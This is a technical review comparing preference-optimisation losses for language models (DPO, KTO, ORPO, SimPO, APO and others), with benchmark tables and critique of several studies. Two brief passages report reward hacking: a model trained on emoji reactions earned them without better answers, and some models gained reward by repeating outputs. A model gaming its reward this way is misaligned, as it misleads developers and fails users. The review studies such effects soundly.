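Few experiments use naturally unpaired feedback, and none of those below compares KTO or BCO with DPO on judgements from the same users. Jung and colleagues name the lack of real benchmarks with good and bad labels as the main limitation of their work. However, in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found that users gave explicit feedback without being asked in up to about 30% of the chats examined by hand. They automatically extracted hundreds of thousands of such judgements from over a million conversations, and models trained on them outperformed the baselines.

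Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, tested KTO on live users. A person describes some abstract shapes, and the model has to pick them out of ten images over several turns. In the next message, the user usually shows whether the last selection was right by saying "good", correcting it or moving on. An unmodified copy of the same base model, IDEFICS2-8B, used these messages to label each selection. The data contains only one selection for each context, so the labels are unpaired from the start.

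Chen and colleagues compared six systems, combining two ways of labelling the messages with three ways of learning from them. The first method fine-tuned the model on positive examples only. The second was a simple reinforcement learning method with a reward of 1 for positive examples and −0.1 for negative ones. The third was KTO, after removing enough negative examples to leave about five positive ones for every four negative. In each round, the systems played about 330 games on the same set of tasks with randomly assigned users, then trained on the results. After three rounds, the best system was one that fine-tuned on positive examples only. Chen and colleagues ran it for three more rounds, and its success rate rose from 31% at the start to 82%.

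So a method that ignores negative feedback beat KTO here, possibly because positive feedback is more informative in this task. Ten images have 1,024 possible subsets, and a positive message identifies a right choice, while a negative one rules out only one of many wrong choices. The systems also differed in more than their losses, since the KTO systems continued from their previous version in each round, while the others retrained from the starting model. The dataset was also small, at around 2,400 turns per round, and selecting images is very different from writing open-ended answers.

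*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) used chat logs from LMSYS, a public collection of conversations with many language models. It compared two ways of training on them. One used KTO to raise the probability of answers that users reacted to positively and lower the probability of those they reacted to negatively. The other regenerated answers and fine-tuned on the new ones. The table gives results for two models on MT-Bench and on WildBench, a test made of real user requests.

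| | MT-Bench, first model | MT-Bench, second model | WildBench, first model | WildBench, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO on positive and negative feedback | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| SFT, new answers in random conversations | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| SFT, new answers after negative feedback | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| SFT, new answers that use the feedback's content | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |

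KTO came last in every column, and by a wide margin on the second model. Fine-tuning had an advantage that no preference loss could match, because it learned from new answers, while KTO learned only from the old ones. But the feedback added little even to fine-tuning, since regenerating answers in random conversations worked about as well as regenerating the ones users had complained about. This suggests that users' reactions only weakly indicated which answers needed improvement, a problem that a better loss would not fix.

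Feedback from a product can still improve a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta used emoji reactions to train a reward model that predicts whether a reply will get a "Love", and then optimised the policy against it. In live tests, the rate of "Love" reactions rose by 28%. Optimising for them also led to reward hacking, where the model finds ways to earn reactions without giving better answers, so the researchers had to balance this goal against others.

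This is the older pipeline with unpaired labels, and it has an advantage over KTO and BCO when the labels depend on the prompt. Some prompts attract more Love reactions than others, whatever the answer. A reward model can learn this as an amount f(x) that it adds to the score of every answer to prompt x. This does no harm in the second stage, because adding f(x) to the reward doesn't change which policy is best. KTO and BCO apply the labels directly to the recorded answers, so they raise the probability of answers to a prompt that attracts many positive reactions, even when those answers are no better than the alternatives.

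## Controlled comparisons on the same pairs

Researchers who introduce a new loss often tune it more carefully than the older methods they compare it with. A controlled comparison trains every method on the same preference pairs, from the same starting model and with a similar hyperparameter search. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses this way, four pairwise and four pointwise. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 of its variants on school mathematics and tested a smaller set of methods at four model sizes.

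### Four pointwise losses

The four pairwise losses are those of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The table gives the pointwise losses for a single pair. Here u_w and u_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, and p_w and p_l are their typical token probabilities, as in ORPO.

| | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| APO-Zero | −σ(β · u_w) + σ(β · u_l) |
| NCA | −log σ(β · u_w) − ½ log σ(−β · u_w) − ½ log σ(−β · u_l) |
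| Cal-DPO | −log σ(u_w − u_l) + (u_w − 1/(2β))² + (u_l + 1/(2β))² |
| ASFT | −log p_w − log(1 − p_l) |

APO-Zero is KTO with the reference point fixed at zero and equal weights. NCA's loss has two terms for the chosen answer, with opposite signs, so it stops raising that answer's probability once β · u_w reaches 0.69, or a log-ratio of 6.9 at β = 0.1. Cal-DPO keeps a DPO term and adds a target log-ratio for each answer. At β = 0.1 the targets are +5 for the chosen answer and −5 for the rejected one. In the running example, the chosen answer is at its target and the rejected answer is 7 above its own.

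ASFT applies a plain cross-entropy to ORPO's odds. In the running example, its loss is 1.605, compared with 0.769 for ORPO's odds term. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that ASFT's loss is never below ORPO's. The same relation holds between BCO's cross-entropy and DPO's loss.

All four losses measure answers against fixed points rather than a moving baseline like KTO's z0 or BCO's δ. The eight methods compared did not include KTO or BCO.

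### ORPO and ASFT after a separate SFT stage

ORPO and the original ASFT add an SFT term on the chosen answer and need no earlier SFT stage. The other six methods start from a model already trained with SFT. To compare all eight in the same way, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT term of ORPO and ASFT into a separate stage. They tested this change on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both stages so that the two-stage models saw no extra data. The one-stage models could train for two passes instead of one, which gave them a similar training budget. The table shows win rates in per cent, with those on AlpacaEval 2 corrected for length.

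| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ORPO after SFT, SFT term kept | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ORPO after SFT, SFT term removed | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| ASFT, one stage | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| ASFT after SFT, SFT term kept | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| ASFT after SFT, SFT term removed | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| DPO after SFT | 23.4 | 17.5 |

ORPO matches DPO when SFT is done as a separate stage and the SFT term is removed from ORPO's loss. If the term stays, ORPO scores no better than before, even when it starts from an SFT model. This may be why ORPO trailed DPO in the experiments by Meng and colleagues, who also started it from an SFT model. Without the term, the loss still raises the probability of the chosen answer. ASFT's loss already includes −log p_w, which is an SFT loss averaged over tokens, so the original version counts SFT twice by adding a separate term for it.

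The second change was to multiply the log-odds by a factor β, which the original losses lack. On AlpacaEval 2, tuning β gained 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On summaries of Reddit posts, it gained 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. ASFT's final win rate on the summaries was 87.2%, so without β it would have been about 44%, roughly 8 points above the SFT model's 35.6%.

A separate SFT stage needs little data. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained SFT models on 1% to 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 conversations) and then applied each method. Between 5% and 10% of the data was enough to reach at least 95% of the score achieved with the full dataset. With less than that, DPO and IPO did best. The researchers did not retune the methods for the smaller SFT sets, so this ranking is less certain than the finding that a small share of the data is enough.

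### Results for the eight losses

In the main comparison, each method was trained with at least six values of β and up to four learning rates, and its best result was reported. The study's experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total. The Llama models were trained on Reddit TL;DR or on UltraFeedback after SFT on UltraChat. Two Qwen 2.5 models were trained on pairs of worked solutions to mathematics problems. The last two columns show their average accuracy on six tests with definite right answers, including GSM8K. The other columns show win rates, with a length correction on AlpacaEval 2. All figures are percentages.

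| | TL;DR, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
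| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On TL;DR, all methods except ASFT have win rates within 2.4 points of each other. The comparison used 500 posts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The methods also differ little on AlpacaEval 2 when a 3B model is trained on UltraFeedback. At 8B, however, the worst pairwise method beats the best pointwise one by 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, where individual scores have standard deviations of about 0.8. On Arena-Hard, the closest pairwise and pointwise methods are only 1.7 points apart, and their confidence intervals overlap.

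Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the grouping with a permutation test. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if the true division produces the largest difference between the group averages, the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can give. At 8B, the p-value was 0.014 on all four measures: AlpacaEval 2 with and without the length correction, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. But it was also 0.014 at 3B on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2 without the correction, so the p-value alone doesn't show that scale matters. The evidence that it does is the size of the difference, which on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 was 0.5 points at 3B and 5.1 at 8B.

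The 8B result doesn't seem to come from uneven tuning. The reported scores are the best of many runs, which favours methods with more runs. The planned grids at 8B had 24 to 36 combinations of β and learning rate for each pointwise method, 18 for DPO and IPO, and seven for SimPO. Every pairwise method also scores higher than every pointwise one when each method's three best runs are averaged.

The results for Mistral 7B divide the same way, with every pairwise method beating every pointwise one on both benchmarks, though sometimes narrowly. On AlpacaEval 2, the pairwise methods IPO and SimPO scored 24.5% and 23.1%, while the pointwise methods Cal-DPO and NCA scored 22.5% and 21.5%. The gap was wider on Arena-Hard, which has no length correction here. IPO scored 15.9% and SimPO 22.3%, compared with 12.7% for Cal-DPO and 12.0% for NCA.

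The mathematics tests are a useful check because they don't depend on an AI judge. The scores of the pairwise and pointwise methods overlap on the 7B model but not on the 14B one, where the pairwise average is 1.5 points higher. That lead comes largely from harder problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the pairwise methods average 54.6% and the pointwise ones 50.8%. On GSM8K, the two groups are level at about 86.5%, and Cal-DPO has the best single score.

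The eight methods differ in several ways, so comparing losses that share the same score gives a cleaner test. ORPO and ASFT both use log-odds, and ORPO leads by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues also used the score from AlphaPO, which reshapes SimPO's reward with an extra parameter, in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On the mathematics tests, the pairwise version scored 29.5% and the pointwise version 29.2% at 7B, and 31.6% and 29.2% at 14B. With a score based on a different measure of divergence from the reference model, the pairwise version again led, by 0.3 points at 7B and 0.9 at 14B. Using log-odds instead of a log-ratio as the score made no consistent difference.

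### The best values of β

The search also shows how far the best settings are from the usual ones. The table lists the β that produced each pairwise method's best result.

| | TL;DR, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Chat, Mistral 7B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
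| SimPO | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The common DPO setting of β = 0.1 was best in only one of six settings, and on Llama 8B the best value was about 30 times smaller. At β = 0.003, a margin of 1 requires a gap of 333 between the log-ratios. The running example, with a gap of 3, has a weight of 0.498, and a pair with a gap of 300 still has a weight of 0.289. A comparison that fixes β at 0.1 for DPO on chat data may therefore understate how well DPO can perform.

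IPO's best β on the chat data implies a target gap of 500. Most of the pull towards that target remains even at a gap of 100, so IPO weights most pairs almost equally. Its defining feature, a limit on the gap, therefore has little effect until late in training and is probably not why IPO did well in these tests.

Methods with a reference model lost less quality when the settings were poor, although their best results were no better. ORPO's three best runs at 8B had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 0.7 for DPO. Developers who can do only a few runs therefore have a reason to prefer DPO.

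### Do pointwise losses waste capacity on the prompt?

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to changes in the average score of the answers to a prompt. In the running example at β = 0.1, DPO raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one with the same weight, 0.426, so the two pushes on the scores add up to zero. A plain cross-entropy on the log-ratios raises the chosen answer with a weight of 0.378 and lowers the rejected one with 0.550, so the net push is downwards. On the earlier prompt where both log-ratios are 6 lower, the net push is upwards. The cross-entropy therefore pushes each prompt's average score towards zero, even when the answers are already in the right order.

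They prove that this total is zero for every pairwise loss and generally not zero for a pointwise one. They hypothesize that a model of limited size uses some of its capacity to remove the differences between prompts, which leaves less for pairs that are hard to order. This should matter only at intermediate difficulty. On an easy task the model can do both, and on a very hard one it can't remove the differences, so in either case the two kinds of loss should perform similarly.

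A small simulation supports the mechanism. Each of 2,000 artificial prompts is a number between 0 and 1 and has two answers with numerical scores, centred so that they average zero. In the biased version, both scores increase by 0.9 if the prompt is below 0.5. A network with one hidden layer of one to eight units learns to rank the answers, with 1,000 runs per configuration. Without the bias, all losses gave equal accuracy. With it, pointwise training removed more of the differences between prompts. The pairwise losses gave clearly better accuracy with three hidden units, but accuracy was similar with one unit and with more than four.

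The link to language models is weaker. To measure the differences between prompts in the trained models, Gorbatovski and colleagues used an intraclass correlation,

2 · (variance of the prompts' average scores) / (variance of all scores) − 1,

which is −1 if scores vary only between the answers to a prompt and 1 if they vary only between prompts. In the 8B models it was higher after pairwise training, as the hypothesis implies. In both sets of 3B models the results were mixed. For the model trained on UltraFeedback, this fits the idea that the task was too hard. For TL;DR it fits less well, because an easy task should leave pointwise training enough capacity to remove the differences, as it did in the larger simulated networks.

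The researchers also don't measure difficulty independently, but call a task intermediate when its results show the gap. Their explanation fits the Qwen results only if mathematics is too hard for the 7B model and intermediate for the 14B model, yet the 7B model solves 83% of GSM8K after DPO.

Results for BCO suggest that differences between prompts may not explain the whole gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. BCO uses the same δ for every prompt, so it can't remove those differences. Yet in experiments by Jung and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B and UltraFeedback, the same model and preference data as here, BCO matched DPO, while cross-entropy without δ did worse. Some of the gap may therefore come from measuring all answers against a fixed zero. ASFT has the least suitable zero, because log-odds are zero at a typical token probability of one half, which has no connection to the reference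 model or the rest of the data. Jung and colleagues did not search over learning rates in that test, so the question remains open. Adding BCO to the eight tuned methods would settle it.

The small values of β raise another difficulty. APO-Zero did best on Llama 8B at β = 0.003, where its weights for the two answers in the running example are both 0.2500. The loss therefore gives almost no incentive to shift the prompt's average. The incentive becomes noticeable only when log-ratios reach the hundreds, which is possible for long answers late in training. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured the differences between prompts in finished models, so we can't tell from their measurements when those differences changed.

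### Twenty losses on school mathematics

In a single-author preprint, Li trained Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in about 240 runs. All the methods used the same code apart from the loss. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, while SFT used the dataset's solutions.

In the widest comparison, Li trained a 1.5B model five times with DPO and five times with each of 19 variants. DPO reached 49.8% on GSM8K. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, and its difference from DPO had a p-value of 0.013. With 19 comparisons, some variants will look better by chance, so Li lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026 (0.05/19). No variant beat DPO by this standard, and only SimPO, with 38.2%, was significantly worse. The pointwise methods fell on both sides of DPO, with 52.2% for Cal-DPO, 50.5% for KTO and 48.1% for a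 version of APO.

The absence of a significant winner is only weak evidence that no variant improves on DPO. DPO's five runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and with so few runs a variant would need a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. The test would probably miss an improvement of 3 or 4 points, which many papers would present as a success. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 variants had identical final losses in all five runs because of a bug in how the random seed reached the data loader. This is hard to reconcile with the variation in accuracy listed for every variant.

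The most striking claim is about model size. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent. Strict scoring counts a correct answer only if it is in the required format, while flexible scoring also accepts other formats.

| | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
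| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO ranks last at the smaller sizes and first at 7B, while SFT does roughly the opposite. Li concludes that rankings from small models don't predict those at 7B. But SimPO's first place depends on the scoring method. With flexible scoring, SimPO is fourth of five at 7B, and DPO is first. Flexible scoring can give a lower result than strict scoring if it picks up a wrong number, for example because the model keeps writing after its answer.

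The 7B result also rests on one run, because the seed bug made repeated runs at that size identical and the corrected reruns covered only the 1.5B and 3B models. Under strict scoring, SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points on 1,319 problems, which is about 1.4 standard errors even before allowing for variation between training runs.

Format distorts the 3B results even more. Before training, the 3B model scores 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible scoring. In the original runs, its flexible score was 44.3% after SFT, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO. The modest gains from SFT and DPO under strict scoring become losses of about 20 points under flexible scoring.

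The 7B models were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so size was not the only change. Li compared LoRA with full training at 3B, found similar results, and attributes the reversal to size. That inference is reasonable, but Li did not train any 7B models without LoRA to confirm it.

The differences between methods nearly disappear outside GSM8K. At 1.5B parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so SimPO's rise from last place on GSM8K to second on MATH is within sampling error. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model on average. Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the trained task. These short runs on school problems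 may also have been too limited to affect performance on other tasks.

### SimPO at a β of 0.1

Li describes the settings for the variants as each method's published defaults, but the SimPO settings are not. Li lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. With Li's values, SimPO's loss reaches 0.693 only when the chosen answer leads by γ/β = 5 in average log-probability per token, which means its typical token is 148 times as probable as the rejected answer's. In the running example both averages are close to −1, so the lead can reach 5 only if the rejected answer becomes extremely improbable.

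The table shows how the weight SimPO gives a pair depends on the chosen answer's lead. The middle column uses typical recommended values, and the last column uses the values that worked best for Qwen 14B in the search by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

| Lead per token | β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | β = 2, γ = 0.5 | β = 20, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.646 | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| −0.1 (running example) | 0.625 | 0.668 | 0.953 |
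| +0.1 | 0.620 | 0.574 | 0.269 |
| +1 | 0.599 | 0.182 | 0.000 |

At β = 0.1, the constant γ far outweighs the difference between the answers, so every pair gets nearly the same weight, however well the model orders it. SimPO then closely resembles length-normalised unlikelihood training, the unweighted method whose summaries degenerated into repetition in the DPO experiments. The small β also shrinks the gradient, but Li used the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels changes in the gradient's overall size.

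This probably accounts for much of SimPO's poor performance on the small models, but it doesn't explain the good strict score at 7B. Either way, the results are for SimPO at an unusual setting. Gorbatovski and colleagues included β = 0.1 in their sweep for Qwen 7B and found that 20 worked best. With that value, SimPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K, below DPO's 83.0%, whereas SimPO had the higher strict score in Li's study. The results aren't directly comparable, because Gorbatovski and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen rather than the chat version.

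### A larger benchmark without fixed pairs

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of algorithms, including several from reinforcement learning. They report testing seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. Each algorithm had the same computing budget and a grid of three values for each of three settings, chosen after talks with the methods' authors. They trained Google's 2B Gemma model, and a 7B Gemma model compared the resulting answers to 200 prompts with those of the SFT model.

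The table gives percentage win rates for the direct methods already introduced and for the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO. REINFORCE is older and simpler than PPO. GRPO compares the reward of each answer with the average reward for several answers to the same prompt.

| | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| DRO | 61 | 58 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
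| SLiC | 48 | 52 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |

Among the direct methods, DPO ties with IPO for first place on TL;DR and leads on Anthropic-HH. Spangher and colleagues name IPO among the consistently top-performing algorithms, but IPO barely beats the SFT model on Anthropic-HH. The win rates have standard errors of a little over 3 points, and the researchers estimate that the judge is right only about 70% of the time.

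DPO's implementation collected new preferences during training, so its result provides little evidence about learning from a fixed dataset. The comparison with KTO also cannot isolate the effect of pairing. Some models got high rewards by repeating the same output, so the researchers advise reading rewards and win rates together.

### The original claims

SimPO's advantage over DPO shrinks most clearly when both methods are tuned equally. Its original lead of 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 falls to 0.8 points on Llama 8B, and on Llama 3B it trails DPO by 0.9. On Arena-Hard, SimPO leads by 2.5 points at 8B, but the confidence intervals overlap. On the mathematics tests, it trails DPO by 1.3 points at both sizes.

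Weak baselines may explain much of the change. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback, as did Gorbatovski and colleagues. SimPO scored similarly on AlpacaEval 2 in the two studies (21.5% and 23.1%), but IPO's score rose from 11.8% to 24.5%, overtaking SimPO's. The studies differ in details such as the SFT model, but these should have affected SimPO too. The most likely reason for IPO's gain is that it needed a much smaller β than earlier studies had used.

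ORPO's odds-based loss performs well, but merging SFT and preference training into a single stage, which Hong and colleagues presented as the method's main benefit, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by about 9 points on Llama 8B. A separate SFT stage on a small dataset recovers most of those points, and the loss needs no reference model, so ORPO still saves some computation.

The claim that KTO matches or beats DPO has had no equally careful test on paired data. Li found the two close up to 3B, with DPO ahead at 7B by 3.6 points under strict scoring and 2.5 under flexible scoring. Li trained both with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is low for KTO. Spangher and colleagues searched learning rates up to 10⁻⁵ and still found KTO 10 to 12 points behind, but DPO had the advantage of fresh comparisons. Both results agree with the lead for pairwise methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues found on larger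 models, but neither compares a well-tuned KTO with a well-tuned DPO on the same 8B model and the same pairs.

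## Where the answers come from and how much they differ

When a controlled comparison ranks losses, the ranking holds only for the pairs used in training. Two answers to the same prompt can differ in length, layout and style as well as in quality, and the loss treats these differences alike. A pair also doesn't show whether the better answer improves on what the model already writes.

### Pairs made by revising an answer

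D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues studied both problems in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets with the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The last column shows how many of the distinct tokens in a pair appear in both answers.

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised (CLAIR) | GPT-4-turbo's revision of the rejected answer | Llama's own answer | 43% |
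| Judged, own answers | Better of two Llama answers | Worse of the two | 39% |
| Judged, other models | Better of two answers by other models | Worse of the two | 18% |
| Stronger model preferred | A stronger model's new answer | Llama's own answer | 24% |

In CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), GPT-4-turbo is prompted to make Llama's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needs no correction. In one case, Llama counts two Parisian restaurants in a table that lists three. The revision corrects the number and keeps the outline of the answer. As a result, much of the difference between the two answers is an improvement.

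### When the chosen answer is worse than the model's own

About 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback come from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a pair has answers rated 8 and 6 out of 10, and the model usually writes answers that would be rated 9. The label correctly prefers the 8, but making that answer more probable could still make the model worse.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore propose two versions of APO. APO-zero raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one. APO-down is for chosen answers that are worse than the model's own, and its loss is

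σ(β · u_w) − σ(β · (u_w − u_l)),

where u_w and u_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. This loss is lowest when both log-ratios are far below zero and the rejected one is much further below. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores at β = 0.1, with a plus sign for a push upwards.

| | Start: log-ratios 0 and 0 | Later: log-ratios 0 and −20 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.500 and −0.500 | +0.119 and −0.119 |
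| APO-zero | +0.250 and −0.250 | +0.250 and −0.105 |
| APO-down | 0 and −0.250 | −0.145 and −0.105 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained each model for 18 passes through the data. After each pass, they tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the average change in points over the 18 tests, first on the June 2024 version and then on the August version. "KTO, paired" is a variant of KTO that processes both answers to a prompt together.

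| | Revised | Judged, own answers | Judged, other models | Stronger model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1.7 / +2.8 | +0.6 / +2.7 | −0.7 / +2.9 | −6.9 / −4.4 |
| KTO, paired | +0.8 / +2.9 | −0.5 / +1.1 | −2.9 / +1.2 | −5.2 / +0.5 |
| APO-zero | +2.9 / +4.4 | 0.0 / +2.2 | −2.0 / +1.3 | −2.7 / −12.0 |
| APO-down | −5.2 / −3.6 | +1.6 / +3.1 | +0.6 / +3.5 | −12.5 / +0.2 |
| SFT on chosen answers | – / +0.9 | – / +2.6 | – / +0.4 | – / +2.7 |

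(The June figures for SFT are left out because one average is higher than the reported maximum, which is impossible.)

APO-zero does best on the revised answers, which are usually better than Llama's own, and APO-down does worst there. APO-down does best on the other models' answers, which are mostly weaker than Llama's. Both results fit the argument that the choice of method should depend on how the answers compare with the model's own. On Llama's own answers, APO-down scores higher on average, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero because its best checkpoints scored higher.

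Their main result, a gain of 7.65 points for APO-zero on the revised answers, also comes from the best of 18 checkpoints. Choosing that checkpoint by its test score inflates the gain. All the losses used the same β and learning rate, so tuning each one might change their ranking. In the eight-loss study, where every method was tuned, APO-zero scored below the pairwise losses on an 8B model.

The clearest evidence about contrast comes from the dataset with a stronger model's new answers. SFT on those answers improved the August score by 2.7 points, so the answers themselves were useful. Training on the contrast between them and Llama's answers mostly hurt performance. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant differences between the two sets of answers. Revising Llama's answers instead removes most of these differences, but it also keeps the chosen answer close to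 what Llama would write, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### KTO and APO-zero without pairs

In an appendix, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split every pair into two separately labeled answers and compared KTO with an unpaired version of APO-zero. The figures are again average changes on the June and August tests.

| | KTO | APO-zero, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| Revised | +1.5 / +4.1 | −1.5 / +1.1 |
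| Judged, own answers | +1.3 / +2.7 | +1.3 / +3.9 |
| Judged, other models | −2.7 / +1.3 | −3.7 / +0.7 |
| Stronger model preferred | −4.7 / −1.2 | −4.6 / +0.5 |

KTO does better on the revised answers and the other models' answers. APO-zero does better on the remaining two datasets, though only the August test shows a real difference there. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that neither loss is better overall, but that on each dataset one of the two is clearly better.

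The second conclusion is doubtful, because splitting the pairs should barely affect APO-zero. Each term of its loss contains only one answer, so the paired and unpaired versions have the same loss on the same data and differ only in batching, implementation and chance. Yet on the August test, splitting the pairs lowered APO-zero's average from +4.4 to +1.1 on the revised answers and raised it from −12.0 to +0.5 on the stronger model's answers. These changes are at least as large as the differences between KTO and APO-zero. The difference in training time is clearer, with KTO taking 40 to 54% longer by the listed times because it has to estimate z0.

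### Answers from the model being trained

Answers sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy, and answers from elsewhere off-policy. On-policy pairs let training correct the model's own mistakes. Using the best loss for each dataset, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that Llama gained 7.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 from training on its own answers and 2.9 from training on other models' answers. On the August version of MixEval-Hard, its own answers gave slightly smaller average gains. Most of the other models were weaker than Llama, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the answers came from.

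*What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives a more controlled result. Its experiments start from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which is Llama 3.1 8B with only supervised fine-tuning, and use a reward model to sort UltraFeedback answers by quality. The researchers then mixed in data with rejected answers from the model itself. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

| | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
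|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality chosen answers | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Low-quality chosen answers | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

A small share of on-policy data added about 5 points when the chosen answers were good and about 2 when they were poor. With good chosen answers and 10% on-policy data, GSM8K accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, but the TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

If every rejected answer comes from the current policy while the chosen answers stay fixed, DPO becomes close to SFT. Because a policy's probabilities add up to 1, the average of ∇ log π_θ(y|x) over its own answers is zero. Early in training, all pairs have about the same weight, so the downward pushes on the rejected answers cancel on average. This leaves the upward push on the chosen answers and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the experiment, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2,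 and SFT on the same chosen answers scored 35.8%.

The researchers also separated the effect of the chosen answers' quality from the effect of the gap between chosen and rejected answers. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, but widening the gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4. The comparison is reasonably fair because the changes in quality and in the gap were of similar size on the reward model's scale.

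### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one, even if it could already write better answers than both. DPO's best policy shows how this is possible. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, if the chosen and rejected answers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, that policy is proportional to

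π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

For DPO, only the ratio of the chosen distribution to the rejected one matters. Suppose 30% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected answers have some useful property, and 50% of the reference model's answers have it. SFT on the chosen answers would lower the model's share towards 30%. The odds of the property are 1.71 times as high in chosen answers as in rejected ones, and DPO at β = 0.1 multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.71¹⁰, or about 219, so its best policy has the property in 99.5% of answers.

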